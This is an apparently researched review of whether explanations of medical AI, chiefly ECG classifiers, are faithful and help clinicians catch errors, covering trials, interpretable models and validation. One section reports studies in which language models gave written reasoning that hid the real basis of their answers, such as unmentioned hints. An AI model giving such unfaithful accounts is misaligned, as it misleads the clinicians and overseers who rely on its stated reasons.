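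An explanation can mislead even when the provider doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a company tries twelve explanation methods on its ECG classifier and keeps the one whose maps cardiologists like best. It has selected for plausibility, and those maps may be no more faithful than the rest. Providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately, and Günther and colleagues cite evidence that outsiders find this hard to detect.

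The conflict is weaker when a provider and a hospital both want accurate diagnoses, but the provider still has a commercial reason to prefer a map that reassures buyers over one that exposes a weakness.

### Written reasons from language models

Some AI systems give their reasons in words. A language model given an ECG report might write that the QRS complex lasts 130 milliseconds and V1 has a double peak, so the patient has right bundle branch block. A cardiologist can check both statements against the tracing, which makes them more useful to her than a red patch on a heatmap. But both statements could be true without being the reason for the model's answer.

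Explanations could also be false. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) had physicians examine GPT-4's written reasoning on medical image questions. In about a third of the cases where the final answer was correct, the reasoning contained an error, most often in the description of the image. A doctor who checked only the answer would have missed these errors.

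Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness more directly in *Walk the Talk?*. They changed one piece of information in a question, such as a symptom, and measured how much the model's answer changed. They then compared the facts that influenced the answer with those the model's explanation had presented as important. On medical questions, they found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the decision.

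Models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar problem. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to general test questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In a hospital, the hint might be a diagnosis suggested in the referral letter. If the model followed the letter without saying so, the cardiologist could mistake its answer for an independent assessment of the ECG.

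Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the percentages may no longer apply. A hospital could run the same kind of test on its own system by removing the suggested diagnosis from the letter and checking whether the answer changes.

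## Do explanations help clinicians decide better?

Explanations sometimes help clinicians make better decisions, but in most experiments they help little more than the AI's prediction alone. There is even less evidence that they help clinicians notice when the prediction is wrong, and some explanations make wrong predictions more persuasive. Most of the experiments used medical images, so there is little evidence on ECGs and intensive care.

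### Trust, agreement, accuracy and rejected errors

A study can measure how much clinicians say they trust an AI system, how often they agree with it, how often their final diagnosis is right, or how often they reject its wrong outputs. Researchers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, an ECG study, 12 cardiologists read reports that explained the model's predictions using SHAP values, and 11 agreed that the reports increased trust. The cardiologists only rated statements about the reports, so the study doesn't show whether the reports would help them diagnose patients more accurately or catch a false label.

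Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. They call reliance appropriate if a clinician follows the model when it is better than she is and ignores it when it is worse.

Human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act depends most on rejecting wrong outputs, because the overseer has to be able to override them. The overseer also has to keep accepting correct outputs, since a doctor who rejected every label would catch all the software's errors but gain nothing from using it.

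Accuracy figures can hide a failure of oversight. Suppose the bundle branch block classifier is right for 90% of patients. If the cardiologist accepts a fraction *a* of its correct labels and rejects a fraction *r* of its wrong ones, her final accuracy on this yes-or-no question is:

0.9 × *a* + 0.1 × *r*

Suppose that without a map she accepts 90% of the correct labels and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, so her accuracy is 87%. With a persuasive map, she accepts 95% of the correct labels but rejects only 40% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 89.5%, but she now misses 60% of the software's errors instead of 40%. These numbers are invented, but some real studies show the same pattern.

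*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirty-three measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured actions such as agreement with the AI. Only five measured all three. Thirteen analysed correct and incorrect advice separately, but only two reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

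### The experiment with deliberately biased models

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey. Participants read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

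The survey had nine of these vignettes. The first two came without AI and measured each clinician's starting accuracy. The next six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last came with a hypothetical colleague's opinion. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the AI predictions either with a heatmap on the X-ray (226 clinicians) or alone (231).

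According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps showed the fault by highlighting bones, whose low density reveals old age, and not the lungs.

The clinicians' average accuracy without AI was 73.0%. It changed as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
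|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 | About 76% |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 | About 77% |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | About 62% |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | About 64% |

With the biased models, accuracy was 2.3 points higher when clinicians saw heatmaps, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have recovered only about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased models. With the standard model, the group with heatmaps gained 1.5 points more than the group without them, a difference that may well be due to chance.

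The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Jabbour told the outlet that her team had expected participants to notice such obviously irrelevant heatmaps and stop relying on the predictions.

This is strong evidence against assuming that doctors will catch a model's errors because a map shows them. The maps seem to have accurately shown what the model used, so more faithful maps would not have solved the problem.

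An online vignette can't show what happens on a ward, where doctors can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. Doctors there also have more at stake and may learn over several months where the software fails. Half of the AI predictions in the survey came from biased models, probably a much higher share than in a working hospital. That could have made participants more suspicious than usual, whereas rare errors in practice may be harder to spot. Participants were also fairly young (median age 34), and specialists who read X-rays every day might have understood the heatmaps better.

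### How often do doctors accept wrong outputs?

Automation bias can be severe even when the software offers no explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

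Doctors also accept false ECG readings in ordinary care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined primary care records from a Swedish region. The ECG machines' software wrongly diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders in 89 of 988 patients. Physicians left 36 of the 89 errors (about 40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners inappropriately as a result.

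In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, physicians changed about 30% of 159,630 automated reports. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the reports they read, while those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. The less experienced physicians may have missed more errors, but we can't tell from these rates alone whether either group changed the right reports.

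### What explanations add to a prediction

A fair test of an explanation compares how clinicians perform with and without it when they see the same prediction. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight and combines very different tasks, so it can't show the average effect.

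The review's results are more informative when split by whether the AI's advice was correct. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's wrong recommendations, and two of those three were also among the five in which overall performance improved. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy while weakening oversight, as in the invented example above.

Later experiments have also found small average gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons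 read 25 brain scans. The review classed only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

| Study | Measure | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Balanced accuracy for melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Neurosurgeons reading brain scans | Accuracy | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Average error in fetal age | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

Balanced accuracy averages the results for melanomas and harmless moles. Only the gain for melanoma was statistically significant, and it was small. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. They had already seen every image with the prediction alone, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the images again.

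In the ultrasound experiment, the prediction alone had reduced clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The explanations compared parts of the scan with parts of training images, and clinicians responded to them very differently. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. As a group, clinicians became slightly more confident with explanations, but there was no significant change in their trust in the model, their reliance on it or the share of that reliance that was appropriate.

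The model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by following it more often. In the stage with explanations, they ignored a better estimate from the model more than twice as often as they followed a worse one. Rejecting good advice also harms patients, and a hospital that monitored only for automation bias would miss these cases.

Post-hoc explanations can also make clinicians rely more on wrong recommendations, as Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, a study of primary care providers deciding how to refer glaucoma patients. The providers working with the AI still did worse than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time.

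Written explanations may be especially persuasive. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large experiment that included clinical experts, found that they led to severe over-reliance but could help when combined with saliency maps.

### The evidence on signals

Only four of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review used ECGs, and only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings. So for the tools discussed here, there is no good estimate of how much an attribution map changes the rate at which doctors catch errors.

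*Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) used written explanations instead of maps in an ECG experiment. Twenty-five cardiology residents and 19 specialists read 20 ECGs with help from a simulated AI whose diagnoses were 70% correct. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or partly irrelevant. The readers rated the correct explanations slightly higher than the wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 44 readers, the experiment could have missed a real difference, but the gap should have been obvious if doctors could easily recognise bad explanations.

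Residents trusted AI significantly more at the end of the experiment than at the start, but specialists' trust did not change significantly. Readers who thought highly of the explanations also tended to finish with more trust in AI (correlation 0.71). These results suggest that an explanation can increase a doctor's trust even when it is wrong.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing attribution maps on signals in professional use. Eight professional sleep scorers looked for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain waves and other signals. They worked with plain AI suggestions or with a transparent version that added DeepLIFT attributions, confidence scores and the model's decision threshold. In some sessions they had AI help from the start, and in others they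 scored the recording first and then used the AI to check their work.

When the scorers used the AI as a final check, the transparent version improved their median performance at finding individual arousals by about 30% compared with the plain version. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with few or no changes. However, transparent help and final checks both took more time, and most of the scorers preferred having help from the start.

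It is unclear how much of that gain came from the attributions, because the confidence scores and threshold appeared with them. The scorers also used a different patient's recording in each condition, and with only eight scorers, differences between recordings could have greatly affected the results. The main comparison used annotations from the clinical dataset used to train the AI, so scorers who followed the AI more closely would tend to do better. Unaided scorers barely agreed with each other beyond chance, so an independent standard is difficult to find.

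Showing clinicians how certain the software is may help even without an explanation. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians diagnosed heart attacks from ECGs more accurately when they saw this information. But their performance fell when the software displayed high certainty, possibly because of automation bias.

Researchers have designed some realistic tests for intensive care. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Such a simulation can safely test whether doctors reject unsafe advice. Jackson and colleagues also cite a separate intensive care simulation in which clinicians followed wrong recommendations less often than correct ones. That result is encouraging, but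 it does not show that explanations caused the difference.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia. The researchers showed them a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead, along with the three main factors behind each alert. Two explanation methods gave different factors for the same patient. In one case, the main factor from one method matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. The clinicians did not consider such disagreements a major concern as long as the alert was accurate.

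That attitude is sensible if the alert is accurate, but nobody at the bedside knows in advance whether it is. The interviews used only correct alerts, so they can't show whether an odd explanation would have made anyone question a false alert.

Most of the ECG readers in *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision if its accuracy was high. One said that in practice "I actually want to know less" because staff already face so much information. The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians find saliency maps somewhat helpful for reassurance, but that the maps rarely change how they manage patients. Reassurance does no harm when the prediction is correct, but a doctor needs a reason to doubt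 a wrong one.

### When explanations helped

The successful studies differ in who used the explanations, what the explanations contained and whether they looked different when the AI was wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help experts or non-experts more. Nicolson and colleagues cite an X-ray study in which explanations helped doctors who did not specialise in the task but gave specialists no significant benefit. Jackson and colleagues describe another study in which explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts. This may be because explanations help non-specialists by persuading them to follow good advice, whereas uncertain advice requires them to weigh the explanation against their own knowledge. If so, the same type of explanation could help a junior doctor in most cases but mislead her when the classifier is wrong.

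The content of the explanation also matters. Chanda and colleagues' system marked a region of the skin and named the feature it had detected there. It used terms dermatologists already use, because the developers had trained it on dermatologists' annotations. These explanations were built into the system rather than added afterwards, so its success is only indirect evidence that a post-hoc map would help. Jackson and colleagues also found that explanations of the individual case worked better than general accounts of the model. This fits the cardiologist's need to judge one label, although two studies that compared different explanations of individual cases found no difference in performance.

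Explanations are most useful for oversight when they look convincing for correct advice and wrong for incorrect advice. In *Fool Me Once?*, this match strongly predicted whether an explanation helped. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a clinician study in which explanations improved a combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. These results are the best evidence for using explanations as an oversight tool.

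The heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment also looked wrong when the model was wrong, yet clinicians kept following the model. They may not have known that bone density reveals age, or they may have treated the heatmap as a guide to where to look rather than as evidence about the model. Training may not help. In the few studies that Jackson and colleagues found on clinicians' knowledge of AI, more knowledge either made no difference to performance or was associated with worse decisions.

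### From a highlighted region to a reason

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) anticipated much of this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that a saliency map shows which parts of the input were important to the model, but users have to infer why. People tend to infer a reason that favors the model, because they assume it relied on the same features they would have used.

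*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes the same problem for skin cancer. Suppose an AI system diagnoses melanoma and its map highlights the lower left of a mole. The dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and concludes that the system used it. But the same area might also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which can accompany melanomas in training photographs, and the map would look the same if the system had used that instead.

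A cardiologist could make the same mistake with a highlighted QRS complex. If she measures the complex and finds it too wide, her diagnosis is sound because she measured it, but she may wrongly conclude that the network also used the width. That could matter later, when she has to decide whether to believe the network's label on a tracing too noisy to measure.

Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They instead recommend "rigorous internal and external validation" of the model (quoted in Nicolson and colleagues).

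The experiments support their conclusion fairly well, though not in every detail. If their argument is right, doctors will be misled when a plausible feature lies inside the highlighted region. In Jabbour's experiment, doctors followed the model even though the highlighted region had nothing to do with the disease, which suggests that the problem is worse than the argument implies. The melanoma results count somewhat against the argument, because an explanation that names the feature as well as marking its location leaves the user less to infer. She still has to trust that the model used the named feature.

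### Explanations for developers and auditors

The best reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that developers and auditors can use explanations even if doctors at the bedside can't. Much of their argument is about decisions for individual patients, and this reply is compatible with that part.

For example, the heatmaps from Jabbour's biased model failed to protect the clinicians in the survey from its bias, but they would have helped a developer find it. A doctor with one patient has only a few seconds to interpret an odd heatmap that highlights the collarbones. A developer could look at 500 heatmaps and notice that they repeatedly highlight bones. She could then ask a radiologist what bones reveal, compare the model's errors in patients over and under 80, and retrain the model if it had learned to use age.

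The developer also has more room for error than the doctor. If a map raises a false alarm during development, she loses some time on an unnecessary test, but a doctor who acts on a false alarm may withhold treatment that her patient needs. The developer can also treat the map as a hypothesis because she has the model and many recordings with known diagnoses, while the doctor usually has to decide before anyone knows the right answer.

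Heatmaps are still an unreliable way to rule out problems with a model. Adebayo and colleagues found that they often fail to reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, so an auditor who sees only sensible maps has learned little. A breakdown of errors by age would have exposed Jabbour's biased model without any heatmap, but the heatmap gives an auditor a reason to check age, among the hundreds of ways to divide the patients.

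Auditing a model with explanations before the hospital starts using it can reduce the number of false labels that reach the cardiologist on duty, but it does not give her a way to recognise the ones that remain. Jabbour likewise told The Hospitalist that researchers should concentrate on careful validation to find biased behaviour before deployment.

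## Could interpretable models or performance evidence serve instead?

Interpretable models and performance evidence could each meet part of the transparency requirements. An interpretable model lets a doctor or patient see how the system reached a result, but it is usually somewhat less accurate on raw ECGs. Test results show how often a model is right, which a hospital needs to know first, but they don't explain why the model gave a particular patient a certain label.

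### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, which are models too complex or secret for people to follow. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong about the black box in the other 10% of cases.

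That argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. An attribution map makes no predictions of its own, so nobody can count how often it agrees with the network. But Rudin also objects that a map doesn't show how the network used the highlighted region, and Ghassemi and colleagues later made the same objection. In Rudin's example, the map of evidence that a photograph contains a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of evidence that it contains a transverse flute.

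Many developers accept black boxes because they expect interpretable models to be less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and blood results. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the results and correcting problems they found in the data.

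An ECG consists of 60,000 voltages that mean little individually, so her argument applies to ECGs only if someone can turn those voltages into meaningful features. This is fairly easy for bundle branch block, because cardiologists already measure the QRS complex.

### From a heartbeat to a label

A generalised additive model gives each feature its own contribution and adds them up:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

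Here *p* is the probability of the diagnosis, and each *f* is a learned curve that a doctor can view as a graph. In an invented example, β₀ is −3.0, a QRS duration of 130 milliseconds adds 2.2, the second peak in lead V1 adds 1.6 and the S wave in V6 adds 0.8. The sum is 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83. If the cardiologist measures the QRS complex again and gets 95 milliseconds, the curve gives −0.5 instead of 2.2, so the sum drops to −1.1 and the probability to 0.25. She could do this calculation with any model of this kind.

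A shapelet is a short stretch of signal that helps to separate two classes, such as an M-shaped complex from V1. The software slides the shapelet *s* along the patient's recording *x* and keeps the distance at the best match:

*d*(*s*, *x*) = minₜ √[Σₖ (*s*ₖ − *x*ₜ₊ₖ)²]

A threshold or a small decision tree then turns the distances into a label. The cardiologist can lay the shapelet over the tracing and judge the match herself.

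Prototype networks also compare the patient's signal with examples, but they do it inside a neural network. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) tried this on single heartbeats. *ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to full 12-lead recordings and 71 diagnoses. For diagnoses that depend on the shape of the beat, the network condenses a ten-second recording into 32 positions, and each prototype covers three of them, a little under a second. The network slides each prototype along the recording, averages the five highest similarity scores, and passes the average to a final layer that weighs all the prototypes. During training, the network replaces each prototype with the closest real segment from a patient who has the diagnosis, so a doctor can see the new patient's heartbeat beside that segment.

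A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, usually a neural network, estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as "QRS at least 120 milliseconds" or "double peak in V1". The second predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see how this affects the diagnosis.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known example of an interpretable model preventing harm is a US research project from the 1990s. It trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

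The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent them home instead. The team could not tell what else the neural network had learned, so they preferred a less accurate but readable model.

Caruana and colleagues (2015) retell the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and describe additive models they later fitted to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a term that doctors could see and correct. Their best additive model, which allowed some pairs of features to interact, had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a standard black-box method. On data like these, Rudin seems to be right about accuracy.

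More testing on patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because patients with asthma there did die less often. This is a serious problem for relying on test results alone. But doctors recognised the bad rule only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A cardiologist reviewing learned waveform shapes may have no such knowledge to check them against.

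### The cost in accuracy on ECGs

Sethi and colleagues tested their prototype network on PTB-XL, a public German dataset. Its AUROC averaged 0.913 over the 71 diagnoses, compared with 0.925 for a black-box model. When the average was weighted by how common each diagnosis was, the figures were 0.907 and 0.908 respectively, so most of the loss is probably on rare diagnoses.

In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on unlabelled ECGs and then applied it to six labelled datasets, with and without a layer of prototypes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over each dataset's labels.

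| Dataset | Network without prototypes | Same network with prototypes | Prototypes after further training | Best black box tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext (structural heart disease) | 0.824 | 0.810 | 0.819 | 0.824 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG (diagnoses and outcomes) | 0.805 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.809 |
| ZZU pECG (heart conditions in children) | 0.810 | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.837 |
| PTB-XL (ECG diagnoses) | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.930 |
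| CinC Georgia (ECG diagnoses) | 0.851 | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.915 |
| CODE-15% (ECG diagnoses and mortality) | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

The first two columns isolate the effect of the prototypes, which lowered the AUROC on four of the six datasets. On EchoNext, using 83 prototypes per diagnosis instead of 14 removed the drop, but no doctor will look through 83 examples. After further training, the prototype model beat the best black box on only one dataset. That comparison still favours the prototypes, because the black boxes in the last column did not get this further training.

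A small gap in AUROC can also mean a large difference in errors. *ECG-IMN* (2026) describes a network that generates a separate set of readable weights for each recording. It reached an AUROC of 0.963 at telling heart attacks from normal ECGs, compared with 0.979 for a black box. In random pairs of one heart attack patient and one healthy person, the readable model therefore ranks 3.7% in the wrong order and the black box 2.1%, which is about three-quarters more errors for the readable model. The network that generates the weights is also as opaque as any other network.

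For some tasks, doctors know of no features to give a model. Cardiologists diagnose structural heart disease mainly with ultrasound, and an ECG may show them no clear sign of it. A prototype can then show a cardiologist the ECG of a past patient with the disease, but she can't see what it has in common with the current patient's. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to check learned patterns by hand for tasks beyond ordinary ECG reading.

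### When a readable model misleads

Prototype networks use their prototypes to make predictions, so Sethi and colleagues call the explanations faithful by design. But the network measures similarity in its own internal representation. A cardiologist who sees two beats side by side will assume that they match in some way she can see, such as a double peak, even though the network may have matched them on electrical noise.

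Song and colleagues asked seven final-year medical students to judge prototypes for four diagnoses, including right bundle branch block. The students rated 66% of the prototypes from a conventionally trained model as good examples of the diagnosis, although the model had classified every case in the study correctly. They approved of 91% of the prototypes from the network trained first on unlabelled ECGs. That network was less accurate on that dataset, so a developer who chose between the two by accuracy would have got the worse explanations.

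Concept bottlenecks can pass on information beyond what their labels describe, a problem called leakage. Suppose the score for "double peak in V1" tends to be 0.91 at one hospital and 0.94 at another. Both scores mean "present", but the second part of the model can use the difference to identify the hospital. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) trained a model on two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five. For digits that were neither, the two scores still predicted better than chance whether the digit was odd or even. Rounding each score to yes or no removes much of the leakage, but also discards legitimate information about uncertainty.

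People can misread even a fully transparent model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments with about 3,800 people, most of whom estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Those who could see a formula with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. The participants were not clinicians, but a busy cardiologist could easily have the same problem.

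An interpretable model helps most with duties that concern individual results. A cardiologist can interpret and override a score more easily when she can check its parts. The hospital can also tell a patient which measurements decided the result, which fits the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure actually applied. Additive models and shapelets do this best, while prototype and concept models still begin with an opaque neural network. With any of these models, the provider still has to document the data and error rates and find out whether doctors rely on the model too much, and the hospital still has to tell patients about the AI where the law requires it.

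### Reading a network from the inside

A simple model is not always realistic. Leonelli argues that the choice Rudin describes no longer exists in many areas that depend on large language models, because a decision tree cannot replace one. Developers of ECG software still have the choice, but some now build on foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of recordings and then adapted to many tasks. Researchers have started to examine what these networks represent internally.

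Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. This is still a post-hoc explanation, though it describes the network's internal workings instead of scoring its inputs.

*CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik, 2026) builds a dictionary of 8,192 features for an ECG foundation model. The features most useful for predicting right bundle branch block respond to the end of the QRS complex in leads V1 and V2, where a cardiologist would also look. Switching off the single feature that contributed most to a prediction of left bundle branch block lowered the score by 0.62 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn a probability of 0.83 into about 0.72. Switching off a random feature made no difference.

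This is better evidence than a plausible picture, because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw the expected effect. However, they measured the effect on a simple predictor they attached to the network, not on a working diagnostic product. Only 2,991 of the 8,192 features passed their filters for automatic description. They also state that the features are not for clinical decisions.

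The features may not be stable either. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders three times on each of six ECG foundation models, changing only the random starting point. On a large US hospital dataset, matched features from different runs had an average similarity of 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 means identical. The sets of features as a whole overlapped much more, at 0.70 to 0.78. A developer can probably learn roughly what such a network represents, but a named feature such as "notch in V2" may depend on the training run.

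It is also easy to mislabel a feature. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, studied models of brain waves. Removing the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles per second) changed the features' activity 7.33 times as much as removing an equally wide band of faster waves. This does not prove that the network has "alpha features", because alpha waves are much stronger and removing them also changes the recording far more. After Cao and colleagues made the two changes equally large, the ratio fell to 1.42.

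For now, these methods give developers ideas about what to test and could contribute to the general description of the model in the technical documentation, but they are not ready to explain a label to a cardiologist or a patient.

### The argument from performance

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors can use a tool responsibly without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Evidence that these drugs helped patients justified their use. London therefore thinks that carefully validating an AI system's accuracy matters more than explaining it. Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, likewise want regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective,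 using clinical trials if necessary. They warn that post-hoc explanations give users a false sense of understanding.

The comparison with drugs is right that a good explanation can't make up for a tool that doesn't work. But a lithium tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, while a classifier's accuracy depends on the recordings it receives. Its accuracy can change with a different ECG machine, a new signal filter or different electrode placement, or after a software update.

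The developer of a sepsis warning tool used by many US hospitals had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found an AUROC of only 0.63 across 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all admissions.

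London could fairly reply that validation exposed the problem, and that an explanation on the screen might not have. A hospital therefore needs results from its own patients and has to keep checking them. Doctors also prescribe drugs to patients whom the trials left out, and they handle this partly by monitoring those patients. Knowing how a drug works helps them predict, for example, which other medicines it might interact with. Knowing that a network relies on a single lead would similarly help a hospital predict when the network will fail.

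### What test results mean for one patient

The share of a model's positive labels that are correct depends on how common the condition is, even if the model's error rates stay the same, so a cardiologist needs the figure for her own clinic. Suppose the ECG classifier finds 90% of bundle branch blocks and correctly clears 95% of people without one. In a cardiology clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have a block, it finds 90 of them and raises 45 false alarms, so a positive label is right 67% of the time. In a screening programme where 10 of 1,000 people have a block, it finds 9 and raises about 50 false alarms, so a positive label is right 15% of the time.

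If the hospital has also checked the scores against its own patients, she may know that about 83 of every 100 people with a score of 0.83 have the block. She still doesn't know whether her patient is one of the other 17. Results for similar patients can tell her more, but these groups quickly become small. If the test data contained 20 people older than 80 with equally noisy recordings and the classifier was right for 18 of them, its true accuracy in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

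Validation covers most of what regulators ask for, including the accuracy figures the EU requires in instructions for use and the evidence the FDA reviews. But it doesn't give a doctor a reason to override one forecast rather than another. It also doesn't meet a patient's right to an explanation under the GDPR, because an error rate doesn't describe how the system used that patient's data.

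## What evidence would make an explanation reliable enough to use?

How much evidence an explanation needs depends on what the provider claims about it. The provider of the ECG classifier needs only fairly weak evidence if it claims just that attribution maps help its engineers find faults, because the engineers can test each suspected fault before acting on it. It needs far more evidence to claim that a cardiologist may rely on a map for an individual patient.

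In *FUTURE-AI* (2023), a consensus guideline for medical AI, 117 experts recommend that developers settle with the intended users, at the design stage, whether they need an explanation and what for. The guideline's examples treat explanations as unnecessary for software that outlines structures on a scan, presumably because a doctor can see whether the outline is right, and as critical for diagnosis. For the ECG classifier, the provider might make any of these claims:

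| What the provider says about the map | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| It helps engineers find faults | The map depends on the network, and engineers have used it to find faults planted on purpose |
| It shows which parts of an ECG the network generally relies on | The map beats a random ranking on this network, for every diagnosis |
| It shows what the network relied on for this patient | The map also works for nearly all individual recordings and survives harmless changes to them |
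| It helps doctors catch wrong labels | Doctors reject more wrong labels with the map than with the label alone |

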